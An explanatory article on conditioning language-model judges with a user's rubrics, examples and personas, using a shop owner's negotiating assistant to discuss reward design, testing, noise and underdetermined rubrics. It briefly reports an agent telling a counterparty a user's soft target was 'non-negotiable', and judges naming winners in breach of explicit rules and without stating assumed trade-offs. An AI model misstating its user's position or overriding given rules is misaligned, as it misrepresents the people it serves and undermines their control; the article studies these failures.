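# Conditioning language-model judges on a user's rubrics, examples and personas

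## How a language model scores outcomes for a user, and what it falls back on

A language model can act as a judge. Given a text and a question about its quality, it returns a score or picks the better of two texts. People want many things from an assistant that no program can check, such as a tactful email or a negotiation that goes well, so developers use these judges to train other AI systems. The judge's verdict becomes the reward, which is the number the system being trained learns to increase. That system is called the policy.

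A language-model judge needs a standard to reach a verdict. If the user has supplied one, the judge can try to apply it. Otherwise, it falls back on whatever standard it absorbed in training, which is roughly what most people would favour in most cases of that kind. The verdict it reaches this way is its default, and a judge with no information about the user is an unconditioned judge. Defaults work well for most users but badly for a user with an atypical goal, meaning one under which the right verdict often differs from the default.

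### A negotiating assistant with an unusual owner

Suppose a shop owner buys packaging from one small supplier and wants to train an assistant to haggle over each batch. The owner would pay up to $1,000 and the supplier would accept as little as $800, so a price of $900 would split the $200 difference evenly. The owner wants a price close to $920 because the owner thinks a supplier who feels well treated is worth more than the extra $20. However, the owner thinks $980 would give away too much money.

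If an unconditioned judge is asked only whether the assistant negotiated well for its client, it will most likely mark the $920 deal as a failure, or at least as worse than a deal at $870, because most buyers take negotiating well to mean getting a low price. Developers of negotiating agents deliberately set much the same standard. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded their agents partly on a score for advancing the user's aim without conceding unfavourable terms. That standard is sensible for nearly everyone, but it would penalise the shop owner's assistant for doing what the owner asked.

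Policies can have the same bias before any judge is used. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) describes a user who called a preference "a strong target, not a hard minimum"; the agent then told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable". The owner may well start with both a policy that bargains too hard and a judge that scores such bargaining favorably.

### From a deal to a reward

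The training loop runs as follows.

1. The policy negotiates with a partner, usually a simulated one, until they settle or give up.
2. A small program writes the outcome out as text, which may be just the final price or the whole transcript.
3. That text goes into the judge's prompt, along with a description of the task, whatever the user has said about the goal, and a question such as "Did the assistant meet this goal?"
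4. The judge answers, and another small program turns the answer into a number.
5. The training algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that behaviour with higher numbers becomes more likely, and the next negotiation begins.

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced prompted judges as a source of reward for training a policy. GPT-3 was the judge, and a few examples in its prompt specified the goal. A variant that takes less compute leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The policy produces several candidates, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-n selection).

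*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had a judge give each output a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of all ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, rather than the single most likely score. For example, if the judge gave a 60% probability to 6 and 40% to 7, the reward would be 6.4. This gave the model being trained a finer signal than a whole number would. The model produced eight outputs for each prompt, and the algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divided by the spread of the group's rewards. Training made outputs above the average more likely and outputs below it less likely.

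This comparison within a group matters for the shop owner. Take four candidate deals, with scores invented for illustration:

| Final price | Unconditioned judge | Relative to group average | Judge that follows the owner | Relative to group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $870 | 8 | +3 | 3 | −2 |
| $900 | 6 | +1 | 6 | +1 |
| $920 | 5 | 0 | 9 | +4 |
| $980 | 1 | −4 | 2 | −3 |

A uniformly harsh judge does no harm here because the subtraction removes the harshness, but ranking the deals in the wrong order does harm. Under the unconditioned judge, the policy drifts toward $870, and the deal the owner wants is not reinforced. Both judges rate $900 as decent and $980 as bad, so someone who spot-checked only those deals would find nothing wrong.

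### Prompted judges, reward models and the pairwise formula

The judge in this loop is a general-purpose language model that follows instructions in its prompt. The main alternative is a reward model, which developers train on people's comparisons to output a reward directly. They start with a language model and add a small component that turns its final internal state into a single number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *JudgeStealer* (2026) compares the two approaches. A prompted judge gets its criteria when it is used, so one model can serve many tasks, though its verdicts may shift with the wording of the prompt or the order of the candidates. A reward model's criteria come from its training data, and it usually gives no explanation. The shop owner can try to redirect a prompted judge by editing a paragraph in its prompt. An ordinary reward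 model has no place for that paragraph, so the owner would need new training data or a model designed to take in facts about the user.

Either kind can score one outcome at a time or compare two. When comparing, the judge doesn't have to keep a consistent scale across thousands of cases, but comparison takes more computation. Comparing every pair of eight candidates takes 28 comparisons, while scoring them singly takes only eight scores, so Liu and colleagues mostly scored outputs singly.

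Comparisons and scores connect through a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each outcome a hidden positive strength and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to a reward r turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 2.2 gives about 90%. Training a reward model means adjusting r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, each of which is a preference pair: two candidate outcomes and a label for the one the person preferred.

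The formula has only one reward function, r, which is a problem when users disagree. Suppose a hard bargainer prefers an $870 deal to a $920 deal nine times in ten, and the shop owner has the opposite preference equally often. The fitted reward for the $870 deal is about 2.2 higher than for the $920 deal using only the bargainer's data, and about 2.2 lower using only the owner's. With equal amounts of data from both, each deal wins half the time, so the best-fitting difference is zero and the reward model can't predict which deal either user prefers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates the same problem with one user who likes formal answers and another who likes casual ones.

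The minority does worse when the groups are unequal. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) considers annotators who split 60 to 40 between direct answers and answers with careful caveats, and argues that training on the average will optimise for directness. With 60 hard bargainers for every 40 people like the shop owner, the $870 deal wins 58% of the pooled comparisons and its reward is only 0.32 higher. But a system that keeps the highest-reward candidate picks $870 every time, so people like the shop owner get a deal they would reject nine times in ten.

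A reward model's default comes partly from the language model it is built on, as well as from pooled labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open-weight reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They scored single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships. The gap persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical preference data and settings, and they traced it to the underlying language models. This bias could matter to a user who puts a relationship ahead of a sum of money, though ranking single words is a different task from judging deals.

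The remedy is to make the reward in the formula depend on the user. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, write this reward as r(x, y | z), where x is the prompt, y is the response and z is information about the user. The same deal can then get a high reward for the owner and a low one for the bargainer. Conditioning means giving z to a reward model or a prompted judge.

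### The default as a prior belief

Bayesian inference, the mathematics of revising beliefs on evidence, offers one way to think about how much information it takes to move a judge off its default. It starts with a belief, called the prior, and updates it on evidence to get a new belief, called the posterior. In this picture, an unconditioned judge has a prior about what users want. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) gives an example from flight booking, where language models without special training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that judges of recommendations lean toward whatever is popular when they have no evidence about the user.

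Suppose the judge's prior odds are 4 to 1 that the shop owner has the usual goal, a low price, and not the unusual one of leaving the supplier slightly ahead. That puts the unusual goal at 20%. The owner now shows the judge past deals with a verdict on each. Suppose each verdict is 1.5 times as probable if the owner has the unusual goal as it is if the owner has the usual one. (The evidence is weak because a verdict in favour of a dearer deal could have other causes, such as faster delivery.) Bayes' rule divides the odds for the usual goal by 1.5 each time:

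- after one example, 2.67 to 1
- after two, 1.78 to 1
- after three, 1.19 to 1
- after four, 0.79 to 1

With four examples, the unusual goal becomes slightly more likely than the default, at 56%. Reaching 90% would take nine. If the odds had started at 20 to 1 in favour of the default, it would take eight examples to make the unusual goal more likely. The strength of each example matters as much as the number, and a single verdict that favoured the unusual goal by 5 to 1 would outweigh the original 4 to 1 odds against it. The calculation also assumes that each example adds new evidence, which five near-copies of the same deal would not.

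This is how an ideal reasoner would update, but real judges may not update this way. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) had models infer a simulated traveller's tastes from five rounds of choices among three flights. An ideal Bayesian assistant reached 81% accuracy. The language models, which are now old, finished between 37% and 58%, and most improved little after the first round. Training can narrow the gap. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the same small models, Gemma 2 9B. Its agreement with the ideal assistant was near chance before training and 84% after training on that assistant's recommendations.

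Evidence may also add up more slowly than the ideal sum implies. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a belief-updating model to how language models learn patterns in their prompts. In that model, support for a hypothesis grows less than proportionally with the amount of context, and the tipping point is (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds for the hypothesis, γ can be read as the weight of one unit of evidence, and α measures how quickly extra evidence loses force. With the shop owner's numbers and α at zero, the tipping point is 3.4, so four examples are needed. If α is one half, a value picked only for illustration, it rises to 11.7, so twelve are needed.

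Language models can also update too much. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on evidence from biology. They found updates larger than the outcomes justified, as well as effects of the order in which evidence arrived. Biology experiments are not a user's verdicts, so the results are only weak evidence of how a judge would treat the shop owner, but they suggest that newer models still don't follow Bayes' rule reliably. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) avoids relying on a language model to do so. The language model supplies only the prior over a user's trade-offs, and a separate statistical model of choice incorporates the user's decisions.

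### Five ways to condition a judge

A user has five main ways to supply the missing information.

- A rubric states in writing the criteria by which the judge should score, for instance that the supplier should get between 55% and 65% of the $200.
- Labelled examples place past deals in the judge's prompt together with the owner's own verdict on each.
- A description of the user, either a short persona or a longer value profile stating what the person cares about, leaves the judge to work out which deals such a person would want.
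- Explicit weights fix how much each quality counts, so that the judge scores price and goodwill separately and a formula combines the scores in the owner's proportions.
- Training on the user's own labels changes the judge's parameters, so the owner's standard no longer has to fit in a prompt.

These can be combined, as in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026). Its judge scores one criterion at a time, using a prompt that gives the level this user wants on a scale from 1 to 5 and the reason that level suits them. The scores are then combined using user-specific weights. The prompt also instructs the judge to check whether a response hits the right level for this user, not whether it maximises the criterion. A judge scoring deals for the shop owner needs the same instruction, because if it were told only to reward generosity toward the supplier, it would give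 its top score to the deal at $980.

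## Testing whether a judge follows the user or its default

A conditioned judge can agree with the user most of the time even if the conditioning did nothing. To test whether it worked, the shop owner needs cases where they disagree with the judge's default, and has to find them before changing anything.

### The test

The owner should run the first three steps before any conditioning, and the last two after each change to the judge's prompt or parameters.

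1. The owner goes through pairs of deals and picks the better one in each, without seeing the judge's choice. None of these pairs may later go into the judge's prompt as a labelled example.
2. The unconditioned judge compares the same pairs, seeing each pair in both orders.
3. The owner marks the departure items, which are the pairs where the owner's verdict differs from the default.
4. The conditioned judge compares all the pairs, including those the default already got right.
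5. The owner scores the departure items and the rest separately. Departure accuracy is the share of departure items on which the conditioned judge gives the owner's verdict. The score on the rest shows what the conditioning broke.

Testing both orders of the answers matters because position alone can decide a close case. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, mostly favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

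The first three steps are worth doing even without the rest. If the judge's default verdict differs from the owner's on only four of 200 pairs, conditioning can add at most two percentage points of accuracy, and the owner may be better off using the judge without it.

### A worked example with 200 comparisons

Suppose the owner labels 200 pairs and the judge's default verdicts match 160 of those labels. The owner then adds a rubric and runs the judge again.

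| | Pairs | Default right | Conditioned judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default matches the owner | 160 | 160 | 152 |
| Departure items | 40 | 0 | 18 |
| All pairs | 200 | 160 (80%) | 170 (85%) |

Conditioning raises overall accuracy only from 80% to 85%, because it corrects some of the default errors but adds a few new ones. Departure accuracy is 45%, so the judge still gives the default verdict on 22 of the 40 pairs where the owner wanted something else. It also gets 8 pairs wrong that the unconditioned judge got right. A typical new error would be preferring a deal at $980 to one at $900. A policy trained on the conditioned judge's verdicts would be rewarded for mistakes that the unconditioned judge would have penalised.

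Forty departure items give only a rough estimate of departure accuracy. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n items is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 7.9 points here, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 15 points. The true departure accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many departure items, which means 160 departures, or about 800 comparisons in total if one in five is a departure. The overall gain of 5 points also has a margin of about 5 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for such margins, for differences between two models and for planning how large a test should be.

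Few shop owners will label 800 pairs. An owner who only wants to know which of two judges is better can label just the pairs on which they disagree, because the other pairs can't affect the difference in the judges' accuracy. There are 26 such pairs in the example (18 gained and 8 lost). These labels aren't enough to calculate departure accuracy, because they leave out the 22 departures that both judges get wrong. The owner could also add extra pairs that are likely to be departures, such as a deal just under $900 against one at $920, but the overall accuracy on that test shouldn't then be taken as typical.

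### Why noise seems to repair departure items

Language-model judges don't always give the same verdict twice. Yagubyan had two older OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, in shuffled order, and on average 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority verdict. Setting the temperature, which controls the output's randomness, to zero cut this to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Newer judges have the problem too. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges, including GPT-5.4, twice on identical prompts at temperature zero. The two runs gave exactly the same score 64% to 98% of the time, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

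This distorts departure accuracy because the departure items are the pairs on which the unconditioned judge disagreed with the owner in one particular run. Some of these disagreements are real, but others are slips, where the judge would normally have sided with the owner. Most slips disappear when the same judge is rerun unchanged.

Suppose the judge has a usual verdict on every pair and departs from it at random with probability e. Whether or not the usual verdict is the owner's, the chance that a pair comes out wrong in the first run and right in the second is e(1−e). Over 200 pairs, a plain re-run would seem to repair

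- about 4 pairs if e is 2%
- about 10 pairs if e is 5%
- 18 pairs if e is 10%.

So at 10%, an unconditioned judge would repair 18 of its 40 departure items by luck, exactly as many as the conditioned judge repaired in the example. (It would also lose about 18 of the other 160, and the conditioned judge lost only 8, so noise of this kind wouldn't explain the whole result. Departure accuracy alone would not have revealed that.)

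The owner can fix this by choosing departure items in one run and scoring them in another. The owner runs the unconditioned judge again on the chosen items and compares the conditioned judge's score with that second score rather than with zero. If the unconditioned judge gets 4 of the 40 right on the second run, conditioning has gained about 14. Marking departures by majority vote over several runs also helps, though Yagubyan's judges needed 11 repeats on average before the majority matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

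*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) contains an extreme case of selecting on noise. Anthropic's small Haiku model retried problems it had solved once and failed on 59% of those from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 83% of those from HLE, a very hard exam. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), an untrained model that took the same mathematics test twice appeared to forget nine problems and learn six.

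Psychologists call this regression to the mean. *Regressive research* points out that if a test of awareness were no better than a coin toss, the participants it classed as "unaware" would still seem to perform well, and a researcher could mistake this for unconscious perception. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared language models on repeated tests and found that questions with low starting accuracy mostly improved while those with high accuracy mostly got worse, as regression predicts. But the subject areas that got worse differed between model families, which regression can't explain. It is therefore better to measure the noise with a re-run than to dismiss every repair as luck.

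The same problem arises when an owner tries several rubrics and keeps the best. If four rubrics all had a true departure accuracy of 45% and their errors were independent, the highest of their four scores on 40 items would average about 53%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) kept the best of four rewritten prompts and found that the prompt's measured advantage shrank on held-out items by about the amount expected from noise. The owner should therefore score the winning rubric on pairs that were not used to choose it.

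### Reversing the goal and counting flips

If a conditioned judge beats a re-run of the unconditioned judge, the added text helped, but not necessarily because the judge followed this particular user.

A judge that follows a goal should change its verdicts when the goal changes. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the conditioning information changes, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts should flip. Every verdict should flip if the owner reverses the goal, so that the better deal becomes the worse one, or reverses every label on the examples in the prompt. Only some should flip if the owner swaps in a hard bargainer's goal. For example, the verdict on $870 against $920 should flip, but the one on $900 against $980 should stay the same because both users would take the $900 deal.

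It also matters which verdicts flip. Suppose the two goals pick different winners on 60 of the 200 pairs, and the judge flips 45 verdicts, including 15 among the 140 pairs that should not have changed. The judge then made only half of the required flips, whereas counting all 45 would give three quarters.

Changing the criteria while keeping the answers fixed can catch a judge that scores well while ignoring its instructions, perhaps because its default happens to suit the user. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers. The judge's verdict flipped as expected in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and now old, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so current judges probably do better. They can still fall well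 short. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found that 13 judges made, on average, about a third of the flips that altered safety policies required.

Some flips are noise, so the owner also needs to know how many verdicts change when the prompt stays the same. Kim and colleagues show that the raw count can mislead. They reversed the scoring scale, so that 1 meant excellent, and then converted the scores back, which should have changed nothing. On a set of summaries, 19% of scores from Google's Gemma 4 31B and 18% from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 changed. But a plain repeat changed only 2% of Gemma's scores, compared with 14% of GPT-5.4's, so reversing the scale added 17 percentage points of disagreement for Gemma and only 4 for GPT-5.4.

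Yagubyan tried two prompts with the same meaning and got different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. So a verdict that flips when the user's goal changes is good evidence that the judge follows the user only if paraphrasing the original goal doesn't also change that verdict.

### Another user, a constant answer and the user's own consistency

A judge can also improve for reasons unrelated to the owner. Any set of labelled examples shows the judge what sort of answer to give, and any long description may make it reason for longer. To rule this out, the owner replaces the conditioning with another user's information, in the same form and at the same length, and scores the result against the owner's verdicts. Only the original judge's margin over that score comes from information about the owner. The other user's tastes need to differ from the owner's, because similar tastes would raise the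 control's score, so it's safer to average over several people. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used this control along with several of the others described here.

The judge also has to beat a constant answer. If the owner says that 70% of deals met the goal, always answering yes is right 70% of the time. It can score even higher on departure items. If the default's only mistakes are to say no where the owner says yes, always answering yes gets 100% of departure items right, and its errors appear only on the other items. For pairs, the equivalent is a crude rule such as "choose the more expensive deal", which corrects the default's answer on $870 against $920 but gets $920 against $980 wrong.

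Even judges with plenty of information about a user often fail to beat a baseline that always predicts the most common answer. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judges tried to predict whether people would like parts of a personalised research assistant's output. They had the same context as the users, plus six examples, but none did significantly better than the baseline. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected judgments from 87 people on answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. A judge with access to each person's memories (stored facts about them and their preferences) predicted their clear preferences 59.6% of the time, close to the baseline score.

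The user's consistency needs checking too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same side in 68% of them. They did so in 74% of comparisons where their first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight.

That is a small sample, but it raises a problem for the worked example. In the simplest model, a user who repeats 68% of verdicts slips on 20% of them, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Over 200 verdicts, that user would produce all 40 departure items by accident, even if the default matched their real preferences perfectly. The true number would differ, because real slips probably cluster in close cases and some changes of verdict are changes of mind, but the owner can't assume that a departure item reflects an unusual goal.

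The owner should therefore judge the 40 departure items again a few days later and drop those where the verdict changes. If all 40 were slips at the 20% rate, this would remove about 32 of them. Mixing in some of the other 160 pairs keeps the owner from knowing which items are in doubt and gives an estimate of the owner's overall consistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats repeat agreement near 50% on two-way choices as a sign that the person probably has no real preference on those questions, in which case no conditioning method could recover one.

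### Moving away from the default and moving toward the user

A high flip rate shows that conditioning moves the judge, but the judge may move in the wrong direction or too far. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, express the difference as

gain = D(default, human target) − D(conditioned, human target),

where D is a measure of how far apart two sets of answers are. The gain is positive only if conditioning brings the judge closer to the people it is supposed to match. The distance between the judge's old and new answers doesn't appear in the formula at all.

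Suppose 60% of small-shop owners prefer the $920 deal to the $870 deal. The unconditioned judge picks the $920 deal 30% of the time. When its prompt says that the client owns a small shop, it picks that deal 95% of the time. The judge has moved 65 points, but its distance from the 60% target has grown from 30 points to 35, so the gain is −5. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a similar overshoot in practice, with judges choosing answers that drew on a user's memories far more often than users did. Under ordinary instructions, users preferred those answers in 38.7% of comparisons and the answers without memories in 41.9%.

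For a single user with one verdict on each pair, D can be the share of pairs on which the judge and the user disagree. In the 200-comparison example, the gain is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, the same five points as the rise in overall accuracy. Splitting the pairs again shows a gain of 0.45 on the departure items (before any correction for noise) and −0.05 on the rest. For judges conditioned on groups, Wu and Bodhwani similarly recommend including questions where the groups barely differ and checking that the answers stay largely unchanged. A judge that produces differences on those questions is exaggerating a stereotype.

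Ordinary benchmarks score a judge by how often it agrees with human verdicts, which mostly hides whether it follows the user or its default. If the user's verdict differs from the judge's default on only 5% of items, a judge that ignores the user can score 95%, and one that follows the user perfectly can beat it by only five points. Agreement may not even show that the judge used the rubric. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that a judge can match a person's verdict where the rubric leaves the winner open.

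Pooling results across users can hide even larger errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps these two percentages still correctly predicts that half of all people prefer A, but it is wrong by 60 points about each group. A developer who conditions judges for many users therefore has to report departure accuracy separately for each user.

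## Writing a rubric that settles the comparison

For most owners a rubric is the first thing to try, because it needs no labelled data and takes only minutes to edit. It lists criteria, such as the price or the tone of the messages, and describes the levels for each, which may be just pass and fail. The judge assigns a level on each criterion, and a rule combines the levels into a reward. This rule is easy to leave out, and the judge will usually return a verdict without it.

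### From criteria to a number

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one full version of the process. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist, which stays fixed for every text. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the text. A program adds up the marks for each criterion, divides by the highest possible total and converts the result to the criterion's scale. For example, marks of 2, 1 and 0 on a criterion's three items give 3/6, which becomes a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Finally, a formula fitted to 200 texts with human scores converts the criterion scores into an overall score, correcting for a judge that is harsher or more lenient than people.

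When GPT-4o, an older model, judged student essays, its agreement with human scores was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking it for a single overall score instead gave 0.44. Part of the gain probably comes from the fitted formula, which the single-score method lacked, and few shop owners will score 200 deals to get one.

The judge can score one criterion at a time or read the whole rubric at once. Scoring separately should keep a good impression on one criterion from raising the scores on the others, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini agreed better with people on essays when it scored criteria separately (0.56 against 0.46 for one overall score), but much worse on summaries (0.09 against 0.33). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tried both ways with newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna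 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the choice changed none of its main conclusions. The better reason to ask for separate scores is that the rubric's owner can read them and decide how to combine them.

### A poor rubric and a better one

Suppose the owner's first rubric is "A good deal is fair, efficient and friendly." The judge has to compare a deal at $920, reached after twelve warm messages, with a deal at $900, reached after four curt ones. Most people would call the $900 deal fairer, because it splits the $200 evenly, and more efficient, because it took fewer messages. The $920 deal is better only on friendliness. The owner wants the $920 deal, but the judge can't tell that from the rubric.

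A better rubric would be:

1. Price. The supplier should come out slightly ahead. Any price from $910 to $930 passes. Outside that range, the price closer to $920 is better.
2. Tone. The assistant passes if it gives a reason for each counter-offer and makes no threats.
3. Length. The assistant passes if it settles within fifteen messages.
4. Conflicts. Price decides first. Tone counts only if both prices pass or are equally far from $920, and length counts only if tone is level too. A friendlier conversation never makes up for a worse price.

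This version ranks the four deals from the earlier table in the owner's order: $920, $900, $870, $980. The first rule gives a direction and a limit that rules out $980. If the limits change from batch to batch, the owner can state the range as 55% to 65% of the gap between them. In training, the program that runs the simulated supplier has the supplier's lowest price and can calculate the percentage for the judge.

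Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested similar differences in wording in *RewardAnything*, using a reward model that takes a written principle along with the answers. Their hardest test pairs contained a short, correct answer and a longer, wrong one. On these pairs, the principle "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" sometimes did worse than "Good responses are preferred," which names no criteria. The best of the three wordings put correctness first and added that a concise correct answer always beats a detailed wrong one. A likely reason is that the first principle treated detail as equal to accuracy, while in these pairs accuracy favored the short answer and detail favored the long one.

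### When a rubric determines a winner

Pan and colleagues give a precise test for whether a rubric settles a comparison. Each criterion gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A rubric seldom fixes the weights exactly, so it allows a set of weightings. It determines a winner only if every weighting it allows favours the same candidate.

Their example is the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends only one of the two, in a few words.

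| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total | | | A 0.70, B 0.30 | A 0.30, B 0.70 |

The rubric allows both weightings and any weighting between them. Let x be the vector with an entry of +1 for each criterion on which A is better, −1 for each on which B is better and 0 for each tie. A's lead under the weighting w is w·x. A wins if the smallest lead over all allowed weightings is above zero, and B wins if the largest is below zero. Here the lead ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

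The owner's first rubric has the same flaw. With equal weights on its three criteria, the $900 deal wins by 0.67 to 0.33. With a weight of 0.6 on friendliness and 0.2 on each of the other two, the $920 deal wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

The owner can fix this without setting exact weights. If the criteria are pass or fail and the owner states that price counts for more than everything else together, a deal that passes on price always beats one that fails. Price then has more than half the total weight, so the other criteria can't make up the difference. A strict order of priorities, as in the fourth rule above, has the same effect. Pan and colleagues point out that strict priorities and vetoes need separate rules, because in a weighted sum a large enough advantage on one criterion can always make up for a shortfall on another.

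### What judges do when the winner is open

A judge can name a winner anyway, without stating the trade-off it assumed. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion. The term describes only the verdict, not the judge's internal reasoning.

To measure it, they built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as adding numbers or converting units. Each answer passes or fails on correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In 2,566 pairs, one answer is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In 289 pairs, the answers tie on every criterion. In the other 1,345, each answer is better than the other on at least one criterion.

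In the main test, the judge saw only a list giving the better answer on each criterion, or "same", so it didn't need to read the answers. Under the prompt's rules, it could name a winner only if the other answer was better on no criterion. Otherwise, it had to reply that the answers were equal or that the result was underdetermined. It could not use weights, priorities or majority voting. In one pair, both answers correctly gave 66 as larger than 11, but one left out a required fact and the other exceeded the word limit, so the right reply was "underdetermined".

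Six open-weight judges, running without step-by-step reasoning, correctly judged all 2,855 pairs without a conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still named a winner between 9% (Mistral Small 24B) and 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the time. Swapping the order of the answers changed most of these verdicts. The judges picked the same answer in both orders only 577 times, and always chose the answer that won on more criteria, although the prompt had banned majority voting. When both answers won on the same number of criteria, no judge picked the same answer in both orders.

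Reasoning almost eliminated the problem in this artificial setting. Across every possible combination of the five criteria, three models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 verdicts on conflicts.

Real judges have to read the answers, though, and real rubrics seldom include instructions for conflicts. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, judged 200 of the conflicts from the text of the answers, in both orders, which gave 400 verdicts under each condition. It never named a winner when its prompt included the full rule, but it named one in 176 verdicts (44%) when trade-offs were left unspecified. In 119 of those (29.8% of the 400), it didn't state the trade-off it had assumed. Its own criterion scores showed a conflict every time, so it had not overlooked them. The required output format also differed between the two conditions, so the missing rule may not explain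 the whole change.

### Why defaults enter through the gap

When the rubric doesn't determine the winner, the judge falls back on its default, which is a particular problem for an atypical user. Suppose two users care about the same criteria but weight them differently. They will agree on every pair in which one deal is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and can disagree only when the criteria conflict. A rubric without a trade-off leaves those conflicting pairs open. If the owner's goal is unusual only in its weights, every departure item is therefore one of these pairs. A typical user with the same rubric might never notice the omission, because the judge's default would usually pick the deal that user wanted.

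TradeoffBench shows that judges fill such gaps, but not that they follow popular taste when they do. Its tasks were mostly arithmetic, and the stable verdicts followed the number of criteria on each side. If judges of negotiations also count criteria, an owner who lists speed, brevity and efficiency alongside goodwill may unintentionally let those three outweigh goodwill.

Asking a second judge may not expose the gap. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language-model judges agreed with each other more than with human raters on all seven of their data sets with graded scales. On essays by language learners, for example, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and raters. On six of the seven sets, every judge also gave lower scores on average than the raters did, which could happen if the raters followed conventions missing from the rubric.

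Having the judge write its own rubric doesn't solve this either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that when judges wrote a rubric first, verdicts that changed with the order of the answers fell by 16.1%, and contradictions across a whole set of comparisons fell by 11.0%. But a judge that knows nothing about the owner can only write its default into the rubric, so it would give the wrong verdict on departure items more consistently.

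A complete rule for combining criteria does not settle what each criterion means, and that may matter more. Pan and colleagues showed this without a language model, using MultiPref, in which four people compared the same answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. Under their rule, an answer wins if it is at least as good on all three criteria and better on one. When the rule used a person's own criterion scores, it contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, a rate that may be low partly because people kept their own ratings consistent. When it used the average scores of the other three people, the rate rose to 28.8%. Using one other person's scores was about as bad as using the average.

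A judge can also score the criteria differently than the user would. On 23 pairs where all four people had seen the same conflict, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 verdicts, even though it had the full rule. In all 16, it applied the rule correctly, but to its own criterion scores, which showed no conflict. This is a strong reason to replace "fair" with "$910 to $930", which leaves much less room for interpretation.

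The owner can ask the judge only for criterion scores and have a small program apply the fourth rule. The program can then list each pair that the rubric leaves undecided, so the owner can read those pairs and add any missing rules.

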